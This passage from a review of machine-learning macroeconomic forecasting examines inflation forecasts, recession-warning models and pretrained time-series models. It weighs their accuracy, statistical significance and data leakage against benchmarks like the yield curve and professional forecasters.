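The last column of the table supports this reading. The forecast for the 12-month total is the sum of the twelve monthly forecasts, so small errors in the same direction accumulate. Suppose a method forecasts the same inflation rate every month, 0.1 percentage points above the actual average. Monthly inflation had a standard deviation of 0.27 points, so this bias would raise the monthly RMSE by only 7 percent. Over a year the bias adds up to 1.2 points, as much as the standard deviation of 12-month inflation, and raises the RMSE by 41 percent. An autoregression fitted to data that included the 1970s probably had a bias of this kind, which would explain why the forest beat it by 37 percent on the total but by much less on individual months.

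Nonlinearity accounted for a small part of the gain. The average RMSE ratio across the 13 horizons was 0.76 for linear ridge regression and 0.74 for the forest. Medeiros and colleagues also ran a linear regression on the variables that were most useful in the forest. It was more accurate than the forest only one month ahead, so they concluded that the forest's nonlinearity mattered as well as its variable selection.

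Later results are mixed. Montes-Galdón (2026), in *Deep-π*, cites a 2024 replication in which random forests forecast poorly in 2020–2022. In Goulet Coulombe's quarterly test, the forest beat an autoregression for inflation before the pandemic but not after. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) reports that a forest was competitive for US inflation at 6 and 12 months but less accurate at 1 and 3. It suggests that the longer inflation history among the forest's predictors helped at the longer horizons. According to *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026), most statistical and machine learning models failed to improve meaningfully on the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) one quarter ahead before the pandemic, and nearly all of them did worse after 2021, as did the SPF.

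### A large gain that fails a significance test

Medeiros and colleagues used data as revised by January 2016. Agyekum and Obese instead reconstructed the figures a forecaster would have had each month. They forecast 12-month US inflation from nine predictors: current inflation and two lags, unemployment and its gap from a five-year average, growth in payrolls and GDP, the gap between ten-year and two-year Treasury yields, and inflation in the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE). They kept the models' settings fixed near their defaults.

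| Model | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.81 | 1.29 | 2.14 |
| Phillips curve | 0.84 | 1.40 | 1.94 |
| Linear regression, nine predictors | 0.97 | 1.73 | 2.17 |
| Random forest | 0.92 | 1.28 | 1.91 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.87 | 0.91 | 1.30 |

*RMSE in percentage points with real-time data, after Agyekum and Obese.*

The gain from boosting grows with the horizon for inflation. Boosting was 8 percent less accurate than the no-change forecast at three months, 30 percent more accurate at six and 39 percent more accurate at twelve. At twelve months, its RMSE was also a third below that of the Phillips curve. But the Diebold-Mariano test comparing boosting with the Phillips curve gives a p-value of 0.224, so a gap at least this large would occur about 22 percent of the time if the two methods were equally accurate.

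Squaring the RMSEs gives mean squared errors of 3.75 and 1.70, an average gain of 2.05 per forecast. The test statistic is 1.22, so the standard error of that average must be about 1.7, nearly as large as the gain.

One reason is that the test contains less information than the reported number of forecasts would indicate. Agyekum and Obese report 204 forecasts at this horizon, beginning in February 2007. But they required 84 months of data before a month could enter the sample, and then 60 months of training, so with data from 2000 the first forecast could not have come before 2012. Their p-values match 144 forecasts, not 204. Neighboring 12-month rates also share most of their months, and 144 months contain only 12 separate years.

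The gains were probably also concentrated in a few of those years. Suppose two methods are equally accurate in 11 years and one of them is far better in the twelfth, with a gain of *a*. The average gain and its standard error are then both *a*/12, so the statistic is exactly 1, however large *a* is. With equal gains in two years, it rises to about 1.5, still below the usual thresholds. A single inflation surge can therefore produce a huge difference in RMSE that is not statistically significant.

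Agyekum and Obese compared machine learning methods with the Phillips curve in twelve tests. Only boosting at six months differed significantly at the 10 percent level, with a p-value of 0.097. Even if no method were better or worse than the Phillips curve, chance would produce about one such result in twelve tests.

### Did boosting train on later inflation?

The paper does not make clear whether the training data stopped at the forecast origin. Agyekum and Obese write that they fitted each model to the observations "available up to that point", and that no model had seen the outcome it was forecasting. Both statements could describe a test that dropped every pair whose outcome was still unknown at the origin, or one that dropped only the target itself.

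| Horizon | Unknown outcomes that could enter training | Latest known outcome before the target | Latest leaked outcome before the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 | 3 months | 1 month |
| 6 months | 5 | 6 months | 1 month |
| 12 months | 11 | 12 months | 1 month |

If a model uses data through June 2021 to forecast 12-month inflation in June 2022, the training pair from the previous month would match conditions in May 2021 with inflation in May 2022, which shares 11 of its 12 months with the target. Conditions in May and June 2021 were also much alike, so boosting could put the two months in the same group and nearly reproduce the target. A leak helps little at three months, because the latest legitimate figure is still a good guide, and most at twelve, when that figure is out of date.

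Between three and six months, boosting's RMSE rose by only 4 percent, while the errors of the other seven models rose by 27 to 78 percent. A leak could explain this difference, because a model that always has an outcome from one month before the target need not become much less accurate as the horizon grows. The forest would have gained less from a leak, because Agyekum and Obese required at least five observations in each of its final groups. It's also possible that boosting found a real relationship that the other models missed, and the published description doesn't rule out either explanation.

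### Revised data and the choice of predictors

Agyekum and Obese also ran every model on fully revised data. The differences in accuracy were mostly small, and the only statistically significant one was a result they attribute to a numerical fault. At twelve months, boosting was more accurate with real-time data (RMSE of 1.30) than with revised data (1.45).

The importance of individual predictors changed much more. Agyekum and Obese measured it with Shapley values, which average the change in a forecast from adding a predictor to each possible combination of the others. In the forest's three-month forecasts with revised data, PCE inflation moved the forecast by 0.78 points on average, more than any other predictor. With real-time data, it moved the forecast by only 0.04 points and ranked sixth, while the average effect of current consumer price inflation rose from 0.22 to 0.83 points. The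 forest's accuracy barely changed because the two inflation measures move closely together. Agyekum and Obese conclude that the importance of PCE inflation came largely from hindsight, since forecasters would not have had the revised figures at the time.

Their revision statistics suggest another possible explanation. They put the standard deviation of revisions to 12-month PCE inflation at 3.2 points, and the largest revision to annual GDP growth at 15.1 points. Revisions that large are implausible. BEA's average revision is 1.2 to 1.3 points even for annualized quarterly GDP growth, which fluctuates far more than annual growth.

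A change of base year would produce such numbers. Suppose a price index stood at 110 a year ago and has since risen 2 percent, to 112.2. If statisticians move to a later base year and divide the whole series by 1.07, they publish this year's figure as 104.9. Comparing it with last year's old figure of 110 gives inflation of −4.7 percent. A later base year lowers a price index but raises GDP in constant dollars, so mixing base years would make first estimates of inflation too low and those of growth too high. The signs match the paper's average revisions, which are 1.4 points up for PCE inflation and 1.8 points down for GDP growth.

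If the same figures entered the models, the forest ignored PCE inflation because the real-time series contained errors that no forecaster would have faced. This would also help explain why real-time data hurt the linear regression most, raising its twelve-month RMSE from 1.78 to 2.17, because extreme values can badly distort a regression line, whereas a tree can split them off.

### Two years ahead in the United Kingdom

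*Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* has a cleaner design. Its boosting models trained only on inflation figures already published when each forecast was made, and the researchers chose among 49 combinations of settings by comparing forecast errors over the latest 48 months. Adding macroeconomic series improved the forecasts, compared with using past inflation alone, only after 2020, and the gains were largest at 21 to 24 months.

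| Months ahead | Inflation only, 2015–19 | Macroeconomic series, 2015–19 | Inflation only, 2020–24 | Macroeconomic series, 2020–24 | Individual prices, 2020–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 12 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| 21 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| 23 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
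| 24 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

*Average absolute error for monthly UK inflation, in percentage points.*

The macroeconomic forecast's advantage over the inflation-only forecast jumped from 11 percent at 20 months to 34 percent at 21 months because the inflation-only forecast's error rose from 0.47 to 0.65. The macroeconomic forecast's error also rose, but only slightly. At 12 months, well inside the period that matters for interest rates, the macroeconomic forecast was 10 percent less accurate than the inflation-only one.

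The last column comes from another boosting model, which used features of the distribution of price changes across tens of thousands of products, such as the share of prices that stayed the same. It was less accurate than the inflation-only forecast at all 24 horizons before 2020 and more accurate at 23 of them afterwards. Like the macroeconomic forecast, it missed the rise in inflation but did better during the decline of 2023–24.

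The researchers then combined all three forecasts, shifting weight each month towards those with the smallest recent errors. Before 2020 the combination was on average about 1 percent less accurate than the inflation-only forecast, while a single boosting model with all the predictors did much worse. After 2020 the combination was more accurate than the inflation-only forecast at every horizon, by 16 percent on average. For a central bank, this result is more useful than the gain at two years, because nobody had to know in advance when past inflation would become a poor guide.

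### Did any method foresee 2021?

In *Who Saw It Coming?*, Stevanović (2026) tested how models could have forecast 2021 US inflation using data through December 2020. He applied five machine learning methods, including a random forest and a neural network, to about 128 monthly series. He also fitted an ARMA model, an autoregression that adds part of the latest forecast error to its next forecast.

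| Method | Average forecast for 2021 | RMSE over the 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, average of five methods | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| ARMA, data for 1960–2020 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Autoregression that switches between two regimes | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Autoregression with changing coefficients | 1.7 | 6.0 |
| ARMA, data for 1973–1980 only | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| ARMA plus its forecast errors from 1978–79 | 6.8 | 3.3 |
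| ARMA, more weight on months with similar oil price growth | 7.8 | 2.4 |
| Actual inflation | 6.9 | – |

*Monthly inflation in percent at an annual rate. Forecasts from Stevanović, with the RMSEs calculated from his monthly figures.*

The machine learning forecasts fell from 4.7 percent for January to 2.1 percent for December, while actual inflation rose from 2.9 to 8.3 percent. Human forecasters did little better, as none of the forecasts for 2021 that the SPF, the Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve's policymakers made in the first quarter was above 2.5 percent. When Stevanović updated the machine learning models with each month's new data, their forecasts began to respond in May, but only at short horizons, and the models kept predicting a quick return to low inflation.

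All the models had data on the 1970s. A forest trained on them could in principle have forecast inflation of 7 percent or more, so the limit on its range was not the obstacle. But the years 1973–1980 supplied only 96 of the 732 months, or 13 percent, and conditions in late 2020 did not lead the models to those years. The coefficients of the ARMA model show what this meant. Beyond the first month, its forecasts follow

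1960–2020: next month = 0.49 + 0.86 × this month

1973–1980: next month = 0.83 + 0.90 × this month

With the first equation, forecast inflation settles at 0.49/(1 − 0.86), or 3.5 percent. With the second, it moves toward 8.3 percent, closing a tenth of the remaining gap each month, and rises from 4.4 percent in January to 7.5 percent in December. Stevanović concludes that the composition of the sample caused the failure, not the type of model.

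This shows that a simple model with the right history could have come close, but not that a forecaster could have picked that history with confidence. Stevanović points to signals visible in December 2020: record pressure on supply chains, rapidly recovering oil prices, and very loose monetary and fiscal policy. He made such a forecast himself in May 2021. But the version that adds the errors of 1978–79 depends heavily on the exact months chosen, and its annual average is near-perfect because large misses in both directions offset each other. The version based on oil prices doesn't require the forecaster to choose the history, but its forecasts were unstable when Stevanović repeated the exercise later in 2021. The same signals could also produce false alarms in years when a supply shock fades quickly.

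In early 2021, Montes-Galdón's neural network came somewhat closer to the inflation that followed than professional forecasters did, without anyone choosing a historical episode. It uses 122 monthly series, starting in 1970, to estimate a slow-moving trend in inflation. One version, which fits the trend to best predict inflation over the next 12 months, forecast close to 4 percent for the following year, compared with 2.2 percent from the SPF. Inflation turned out to be 7.3 percent, so the network's error was about a third smaller than the SPF's. Over 36 months of forecasts, from December 2020 to November 2023, that version was more accurate than a no-change forecast and a standard trend model, but only about as accurate as an autoregression. Professional forecasters predicted the later fall in inflation sooner than it did. Part of its lead in 2021 may reflect the high inflation in its training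 data, since Stevanović's ordinary ARMA model forecast 3.5 percent by returning to its long-run average.

The failure of 2021 also makes Agyekum and Obese's boosting result harder to explain. Their sample began in 2007, and US 12-month inflation never exceeded 5.4 percent between 2001 and 2015 but peaked at 9 percent in 2022. Boosting's squared errors at twelve months total about 245 over 144 forecasts. If just a dozen of those forecasts missed by 4 points, as the machine learning methods did for 2021 as a whole, they would account for 192 of that total. The other 132 would then need an RMSE of about 0.6 points, half the standard deviation of 12-month inflation in 1990–2015. The model would have to either be exceptionally accurate in ordinary years or predict much of a surge unlike anything in its training data. Rerunning the test with the last 11 outcomes removed from each training set would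 show whether it did either.

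## Do these methods warn of recessions earlier?

A growth forecast can stay positive while the risk of a recession rises sharply. Suppose growth is 3 percent in normal times and −2 percent in a recession. If the probability of a recession rises from 10 to 40 percent, the best growth forecast falls only from 2.5 to 1 percent. So policymakers also want the probability itself, and some methods forecast it directly by classifying each month as in recession or not.

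In the US, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) decides which months were in recession. According to dates in *Inside the black box* (Chung, 2023), it announced the starts of the last six recessions 4 to 12 months late and their ends 8 to 21 months late. A forecaster who trains a model on recession dates therefore lacks the most recent outcomes, even at short horizons.

### Hits and false alarms

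Recessions are rare. From 1990 to 2024, the US spent 36 of 420 months in recession, so someone who always predicted "no recession" would have been right 91 percent of the time and missed all four. Researchers therefore count the two kinds of error separately. They choose a cutoff, flag every month whose forecast probability reaches it, and calculate

hit rate = recession months flagged / all recession months

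false alarm rate = other months flagged / all other months

Suppose 10 of 100 months are in recession, and a model flags 20 months, 8 of them correctly. The hit rate is 8/10, or 80 percent, and the false alarm rate is 12/90, or 13 percent. Lowering the probability cutoff for flagging a month raises both rates. Missing a recession may do much more harm than a needless warning, so 50 percent is not necessarily the right cutoff. Chung cites earlier studies that used cutoffs between 30 and 60 percent.

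The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible cutoff. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen recession month has a higher forecast probability than a randomly chosen non-recession month. For example, two recession months might have probabilities of 60 and 20 percent, and three non-recession months 30, 10 and 5 percent. The recession month has the higher probability in five of the six possible pairs, so the area is 0.83. Guessing gives an area of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

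Because the area depends only on the ranking, it has the same weakness as R-squared. Halving every probability leaves the area unchanged, even though the forecasts then mean something quite different. The area can also make a model look better than it is when recessions are rare. In the example above, 12 of the 20 warnings were wrong, even though the false alarm rate was only 13 percent. Some researchers therefore also report precision, the share of warnings that were right, which is 40 percent here.

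### The yield curve as a rival

The traditional method uses a single predictor, the term spread, which is the gap between long and short interest rates. Long rates are usually higher. When the central bank has raised short rates and investors expect it to cut them again in a weaker economy, long rates can fall below short ones, and the yield curve is then inverted. A probit regression converts the spread into a probability:

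probability of recession = Φ(β₀ + β₁ × spread)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which keeps the result between zero and one. With made-up coefficients of −0.5 and −0.7, a spread of 2 points gives a probability of 3 percent, a spread of zero gives 31 percent, and a spread of −1 gives 58 percent.

Studies define the outcome differently. The Federal Reserve (2018) estimated the probability of a recession at any time in the next four quarters, so a model could score well just by detecting a recession that was about to start. Liu and Moench (2014), in *What Predicts U.S. Recessions?*, instead predicted whether the economy would be in recession in one particular month. They fitted their models on data up to August 1985 and tested them on the three recessions between then and 2011.

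| Area under the ROC curve | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread only | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Spread now and six months earlier | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Spread only, fitted and scored on 1959–2011 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.69 |

*The first two rows are out-of-sample, after Liu and Moench.*

The spread predicts recessions best 12 to 18 months ahead, far beyond the two quarters at which growth forecasts lose their information. A rate change has most of its effect over a period that includes those months, so the timing makes sense if the same rate rises that invert the curve later slow the economy. The timing also explains why adding the older spread helps so much at short horizons, because for a forecast six months ahead, the spread from six months earlier was observed twelve months before the target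 date.

With one predictor, the probit ranks months by their spread as long as β₁ has the right sign, so errors in estimating the coefficients can't reduce the ROC area. This is an advantage in a small sample. For the same reason, the high scores at 18 and 24 months reflect which three recessions were in the test, and the scores are more modest in the longer sample.

Liu and Moench got still higher scores by adding other variables. Adding share prices raised the area under the ROC curve at three months to 0.96. But they tried more than two dozen variables and reported the three that scored best on the test period at each horizon, so the reported scores are too high on average.

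### Boosting and neural networks

Billakanti and Shin (2025), in *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction*, tested newer methods on the four recessions from 1990 to 2024. They used 122 monthly series and their lags to compare the boosting program XGBoost, at its default settings, with several versions of logit, a close relative of probit. One version converts each series into a variable that equals one when the series is unusually weak and zero otherwise. Each variable is like a tree with a single split, except that the researchers set the cutoffs using a common rule and data from before 1990.

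The mean squared error of the probabilities also measures their content, with recession months counted as one and other months as zero. A constant forecast of 8.6 percent, the share of recession months in the test, has a mean squared error of 0.086 × 0.914 = 0.078.

| Model | ROC area, 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | Content, 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 21 | −8 | −25 |
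| Logit with shrinkage | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 12 | −23 | −54 |
| Logit on eight factors | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 18 | −6 | −38 |
| Logit on yes-or-no variables | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 37 | −5 | −11 |

*Content in percent, calculated from the errors that Billakanti and Shin report.*

At six and twelve months, all four models were less accurate than the constant. The constant has an unfair advantage, because nobody in 1990 knew how rare recessions would be. But a forecaster who always gave the 1960–1989 frequency, about 16 percent, would still have had a mean squared error of 0.085 and beaten all four models at twelve months. The ROC areas show that the models ranked the months fairly well by recession risk, but their probabilities were badly scaled, as were Nyman and Ormerod's growth forecasts six quarters ahead. One of the paper's other combinations, XGBoost on factors extracted from the yes-or-no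 variables, had positive content of about 20 percent at six months, but none did at twelve.

The yield curve alone did about as well as boosting at the longer horizons. Billakanti and Shin also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all hit rates. Random guessing would score 0.086. XGBoost with all the series scored 0.58, 0.34 and 0.35 at three, six and twelve months. A logit that used only whether the term spread was unusually low, now and at a few earlier dates, scored 0.26, 0.33 and 0.38. The other 121 series made boosting much better at detecting a recession three months away but did not provide an earlier warning. At twelve months, XGBoost missed the 2001 recession and raised its probabilities only afterwards.

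The test may even have favored boosting. Billakanti and Shin used revised data, and to forecast January 1990 they apparently trained the models for every horizon on outcomes through December 1989. If so, the twelve-month models were trained on 11 months of outcomes that a forecaster would not yet have known, and this kind of leakage usually helps flexible methods most.

Chung used the data as published each month and still found that neural networks had a large advantage in predicting recessions a year ahead. The test ran from November 2006 to October 2021, with 25 predictors and a cutoff of 50 percent. Two of the networks, the LSTM and the GRU, process the past 12 months of data in order and retain information from one month to the next.

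| Method | 6 months: hits (of 20) | False alarms (of 159) | 12 months: hits (of 20) | False alarms (of 159) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 3 | 19 | 7 | 16 |
| Logit with shrinkage | 16 | 19 | 10 | 26 |
| Ordinary neural network | 10 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| LSTM | 18 | 15 | 11 | 16 |
| GRU | 8 | 17 | 14 | 4 |

*Numbers of months, calculated from the rates that Chung reports.*

Forecasting twelve months ahead, the GRU caught 14 of the 20 recession months and raised four false alarms. At six months, it caught eight and raised 17 false alarms. A forecast made a year ahead is still available six months later, so a reliable method should not do so much worse at the shorter horizon. The reversal suggests that chance in fitting and tuning strongly affected the results.

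The test also contains little more than one recession. Of the 20 recession months, 18 are from the Great Recession and two are from the pandemic recession, which Chung describes as largely unpredictable. Chung entered the term spread as a monthly change, so none of the models had a direct measure of whether the yield curve was inverted. The GRU beat logit, but it was therefore not compared with the yield-curve probit in its usual form. Puglia and Tucker did include that probit when they tested by business cycle, and they found no clear gain from machine learning.

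### The recession that did not come

The years after the 2022 rate rises were a test that nobody could have tuned a model for. By the end of 2022, the US yield curve was strongly inverted. *The Term Spread and the Case of the Missing 2024 Recession* (Chinn, 2026) shows that a model estimated on data through 2019 gave a high probability of recession in 2023–24. *How Uncertain Is the Estimated Probability of a Future Recession?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025) describes a model that adds the gap between the short rate and its three-year average. Its estimated probability of a recession starting within a year was 83 percent around late 2023 and still 75 percent in April 2025.

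Neither recession occurred. On December 3, 2026, none of the four gauges in EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no signals as of Dec. 3* (2026) indicated a recession, and the yield curve was no longer inverted.

One failure does not refute a model, since an 83 percent forecast should be wrong about one time in six, but it can change the estimates a great deal. *The Term Spread As Recession Predictor, Post-2024* (Chinn, 2026) uses a probit model with the term spread and the short rate as predictors. Estimated on data from 1960–2018, with a cutoff of 33 percent, the model catches every recession since 1960 except the pandemic one and gives a false alarm for 2024. When the data run through August 2026, it still gives the false alarm but no longer reaches 33 percent for the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2007–09. The new estimates give a 2024 recession that did not happen a higher probability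 than three that did, so any cutoff low enough to catch those three would also flag 2024.

Chinn and Laurent Ferrara tried to explain the false alarm. Allowing for the term premium, the extra yield that investors demand for holding long-term bonds, hardly helped. Adding expected unemployment did help, and adding the debt service ratio, the share of income that goes to interest and repayments, accounted for the absence of a recession in both the US and Germany. They chose the ratio after the false alarm, so it needs to be tested on new data. It is still more credible than most changes made after a failed forecast, because Borio and colleagues had proposed it as a recession predictor in 2020.

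In Goulet Coulombe's comparison, only the SPF avoided the false signal, and machine learning did not help. The hybrid model's industrial production forecasts went wrong because its linear part relied on the production of nondurable materials, which had usually contracted sharply before recessions. Ordinary boosting has no linear part, yet it predicted an even larger rise in unemployment than the hybrid did. Both kinds of model erred because they had learned a historical pattern that no longer held.

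Professional forecasters deserve some credit for raising few false alarms, but they could hardly raise many several quarters ahead, because they almost never predict a recession that early. Liu and Moench report that Rudebusch and Williams (2009) found the term spread predicted recessions better than professional forecasters did over earlier decades.

### What four recessions can establish

Even a perfect record is weak evidence that a method is reliable if it covers only a few recessions. If a method's true hit rate is *p* and recessions are independent, it catches four out of four with probability *p*⁴. For a *p* of 0.40, that is 2.6 percent, so a record of four out of four barely rules out a method that misses most recessions.

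| Recessions caught | 95 percent interval for the true hit rate |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 29–100 |
| 4 of 4 | 40–100 |
| 3 of 4 | 19–99 |
| 2 of 4 | 7–93 |
| 12 of 12 | 74–100 |

*Percent, from the exact binomial formula.*

Comparing two methods is harder still, because only the recessions that one catches and the other misses show which is better. If the methods are equally good, each has a 50 percent chance of being the one that catches such a recession. One method would have to catch all of the first five before the probability of that happening by chance fell below 5 percent (0.5⁵ = 3.1 percent). The US has had twelve recessions since World War II, one every 64 months on average, according to Liberty Street Economics. At that rate, five more would take about 27 years, and the comparison would take longer if both methods caught or missed any of them.

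Counting months instead of recessions makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the months of one recession resemble each other. Billakanti and Shin allowed for this by resampling blocks of neighboring months. At twelve months, the 95 percent interval for the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.12 to 0.56 for XGBoost and 0.11 to 0.65 for the logit on yes-or-no variables. XGBoost scored higher in a third of the resamples. Even these intervals may be too narrow, because the blocks averaged 12 months and could split the 18-month Great Recession into pieces that count as separate events.

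Data from other countries could give models more recessions to learn from. *Improving Macroeconomic Model Validity and Forecasting Performance with Pooled Country Data* combined data from 50 countries, which increased the observations for its automated machine learning from 211 to 2,581. Pooling reduced the RMSE of standard linear models by an average of 12 percent, and reduced it further for more flexible models. Models trained without any data from the country they forecast kept about 80 percent of the improvement, so economies seem similar enough for the approach to work. But the models forecast GDP growth, so the results are only indirect evidence that pooling improves recession warnings.

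Pooling helps less with testing, because countries often go into recession together. If the outcomes of *n* countries have a correlation of ρ with each other, they are worth

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With a ρ of 0.3, 50 countries count as 3.2, and no number of countries could count as more than 3.3. False alarms can also spread across borders. Chinn and Ferrara found that the term spread had predicted recessions accurately in the US, Canada and Germany before 2020, and that it became less accurate in all three afterwards.

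## Do pretrained forecasting models reach further without tuning?

Combining data from 50 countries gave forecasting models more history to learn from. Time series foundation models take this idea much further. Their developers train one large network on series from many fields, such as energy use, retail sales and the weather, and then publish it. Users can give the network the recent history of a new series and get a forecast without fitting or tuning anything. As with Nyman and Ormerod's default settings, users have few choices to adjust with hindsight. But the network's training data may include the outcomes used to test its forecasts.

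### One network for many series

An autoregression uses a series' history twice, once to estimate its coefficients and again to make the forecast. A pretrained model uses the history only for the forecast. In the notation of Koyuncu, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing BISTRO*, slightly simplified, the difference is

autoregression: forecast = f(history, coefficients estimated from that history)

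pretrained model: forecast = g(history, weights learned from other series)

The weights stay fixed, so they can't overfit the 250 or so quarters of US data that make flexible methods unreliable.

Most of these models are transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT. A transformer cuts the history into short blocks and calculates how much each one matters:

1. Convert each block into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value.
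2. Score an earlier block *j* against the current block *i* by multiplying *i*'s query by *j*'s key, number by number, and adding up the products.
3. Turn the scores *s* into weights that sum to one: weight of *j* = exp(sⱼ) / sum of exp(s) over all blocks.
4. Average the values using these weights, and pass the result to the next layer.

For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 67, 24 and 9 percent. The weights change with the history, although the network's parameters stay the same. Similarly, a random forest gives more weight to past quarters that resemble the present.

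Pretraining helps with economic data only if patterns from other fields carry over. The software company Salesforce trained its Moirai model on 27 billion observations, about 0.1 percent of them economic or financial. Koyuncu and colleagues found that Moirai forecast macroeconomic series poorly and that additional predictors had little effect on its forecasts.

### Why an expanding window is not enough

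An expanding window limits the history given to a pretrained model, but it doesn't remove later data from what the model learned in training. Suppose a researcher uses a model from 2025 to forecast 2009 with data through 2008. If the training data included US employment through 2024, the model's weights may reflect the slump and the recovery. Retraining the model at every forecast origin, using only the data available at the time, would solve the problem, but few institutions could afford to do this with a large model.

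The weights may also reflect revised figures that a forecaster didn't have at the time. Researchers can avoid both problems by testing a model only on data published after its release, but this takes time. Amazon's Chronos-2 was released in October 2025, so by December 2026 the first twelve-month forecasts made after its release had only just reached their target dates.

### Training on simulated economies

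Carriero and colleagues designed their model, MACROCAST, to prevent both kinds of leakage. They trained it as follows:

1. Pretrain the network on about ten million artificial series with trends, cycles, jumps and spikes. This takes about 28 hours on one graphics processor and involves no real data.
2. Take the vintage of US data available at the forecast origin, and estimate factor models, Bayesian vector autoregressions (BVARs) and simple autoregressions on it.
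3. Simulate 1,200 artificial data sets from these models. Create another 900 by joining randomly chosen stretches of the vintage data.
4. Train the pretrained network further on these 2,100 data sets, which takes about nine minutes, and make the forecasts.
5. For the next vintage, return to the pretrained network and repeat steps 2 to 4.

The network has only about one million parameters, compared with 120 million for Chronos-2. It isn't a transformer but a recurrent network, which reads the data one month at a time and summarizes the past in a set of numbers called the state:

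new state = A × old state + B × this month's data

A and B themselves depend on this month's data, so the model can respond differently to large and small shocks.

This procedure keeps later data out of the training, but the design still relies on some hindsight. Carriero and colleagues fixed the settings of their simulations instead of tuning them, but they chose those settings in 2026, already knowing about the financial crisis and the pandemic. They acknowledge that their choice of data transformations also relies on earlier work that used the full, revised sample.

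Simulated data contain only the relationships in the model that produced them. The 1,200 data sets from step 3 are all linear, so MACROCAST has to learn any nonlinear patterns from the artificial series or the resampled data. *Learning the Macroeconomic Language* (2025) trains a transformer on historical data plus simulations from an estimated economic model. The simulations supply plenty of examples, but they would lack any crisis mechanism missing from the economic model.

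### A growing lead and a vanishing gain

Carriero and colleagues tested MACROCAST on 123 monthly US series from August 1999 to December 2024. They scored the forecasts against data published about six months after the target month, and left out forecasts for January to June 2020. They ran Chronos-2 and a small version of Moirai 2 as released.

| Model | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
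|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACROCAST | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Moirai 2 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.002 | 1.001 | 1.003 |
| Factor model | 0.979 | 1.004 | 1.005 | 1.004 | 1.007 |
| BVAR | 0.991 | 1.017 | 1.013 | 1.019 | 1.029 |

*Median RMSE ratio to an AR(1) across 123 series, after Carriero and colleagues.*

MACROCAST's lead over the BVAR grows from about 2 percent at one month to 3 percent at twelve, based on the ratio of their medians. Its lead over the AR(1), however, shrinks from 2.9 to 0.5 percent. The lead over the BVAR grows only because the BVAR gets worse, so it is not evidence of a longer useful horizon.

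For most of these series, the target is a single month's change. An AR(1) forecast of that change a year ahead is usually close to the long-run average, so a ratio of 0.995 corresponds to content of only about 1 percent. Galbraith and Tkacz set the threshold for a useful forecast at 5 percent.

MACROCAST's main strength is that it rarely does much worse than the AR(1). It beat the AR(1) for 86 percent of the series at one month and about 75 percent at twelve, while the BVAR's share fell from 53 to 17 percent. At twelve months, the BVAR and the factor model had errors more than 10 percent larger than the AR(1)'s for roughly a quarter of the series. MACROCAST may be reliable because it was trained on many different simulated economies, which would make it less likely to overfit a short history. Its gains were statistically significant for more than half of the series at one month, but not at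 longer horizons.

Single-month targets also help explain why the gains are much smaller than those of Goulet Coulombe and colleagues' random forest, which forecast average changes over the whole period up to the horizon. For most price series, the target is even harder to forecast because it is the change in the monthly inflation rate. The ratio for prices, about 0.998 from three months onward, is therefore weak evidence about whether MACROCAST can forecast inflation over the coming year.

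### Employment and housing

The medians hide large differences between series.

| MACROCAST | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll employment | 0.747 | 0.851 | 0.849 | 0.859 | 0.900 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.958 | 0.980 | 0.992 | 1.001 | 1.001 |
| Industrial production | 0.987 | 0.974 | 0.992 | 0.998 | 1.002 |
| Federal funds rate | 0.863 | 0.893 | 0.952 | 0.984 | 0.989 |

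*RMSE ratio to an AR(1), after Carriero and colleagues. The federal funds rate is the Federal Reserve's policy rate.*

MACROCAST's clearest success is with employment, where its squared error at twelve months was 19 percent below the AR(1)'s, a gain significant at the 10 percent level. The AR(1)'s single lag probably doesn't explain this result by itself, because the factor model could use more lags and was slightly less accurate than the AR(1) at this horizon. As with the SPF's GDP forecasts, though, some of the gain may only reflect a change in average US employment growth, which has been slower since 2000 than in earlier decades.

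MACROCAST's advantage in forecasting unemployment and industrial production almost disappears after six months. Most of its advantage in the labor market came around the 2001 recession and the financial crisis. The AR(1) was hard to beat in the calm years between crises, and it predicted unemployment better than MACROCAST in 2022–2024.

TabPFN, the pretrained model in Goulet Coulombe's quarterly test, was similarly unstable. It was the most accurate method for unemployment four quarters ahead before the pandemic, but afterwards its errors were about twice the SPF's.

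The results by group show one exception to the general pattern.

| Group | MACROCAST, 1 month | 12 months | Chronos-2, 1 month | 12 months | BVAR, 1 month | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
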